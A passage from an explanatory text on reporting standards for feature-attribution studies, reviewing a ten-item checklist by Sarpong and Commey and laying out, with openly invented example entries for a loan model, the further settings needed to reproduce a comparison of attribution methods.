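Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Four items cover the setup: the model and the exact output explained, the features and any processing of the scores, the baseline, and what it means for a feature to be absent. Three cover the calculation: the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the approximation error with its random seeds. The last three are a check that the map depends on the model or its training data, at least one measure each of fidelity and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

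The checklist is a good start, but it isn't enough to reproduce a comparison. Its worked example for an image classifier includes a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02 and an insertion score of 0.74. It omits the norm, the number of altered copies, the rescaling of the maps, and the baseline and step size of the insertion test, any of which can change the result, as earlier sections showed. The only other example, for a credit model, includes infidelity but no measure of stability, although both are on the checklist. The checklist also omits sparsity.

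A comparison like the one between P, Q, R and S therefore needs more detail. The entries below are again invented:

| What to state | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model and output | version 3 of the loan model; log-odds of approval |
| Inputs | 1,000 applications, drawn at random from those the model never trained on |
| Features and scores | 20 columns; signs kept; each map divided by its Euclidean norm |
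| Settings of each method | baseline, number of steps or samples, random seeds, software version |
| Insertion and deletion | median applicant as baseline; one feature per step; sorted by signed score; ties broken at random 20 times; curves rescaled from 0 to 1 |
| Sensitivity | 50 copies; standardised features moved by up to 0.1; Euclidean distance between maps; copies with a changed decision excluded |
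| Sparsity | number of features holding 90% of the total magnitude |
| Controls | scores for random orders; maps from a model with shuffled training labels |
| Selection rule | the requirements and measures, with the date on which the bank fixed them |
| Results | scores for every applicant and every method, including R and S |

The last row matters because another team can't repeat the choice with different requirements from a table of averages. With the individual scores, a team that needs more stability can set its own limit and check whether Q really beats R.

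If a second team gets a different ranking, Sarpong and Commey suggest that the teams first confirm that they explained the same output with the same features, then compare baselines and definitions of absence, and then rerun each method with more computation to measure its approximation error. The teams should conclude that the methods themselves disagree only if all of these match.
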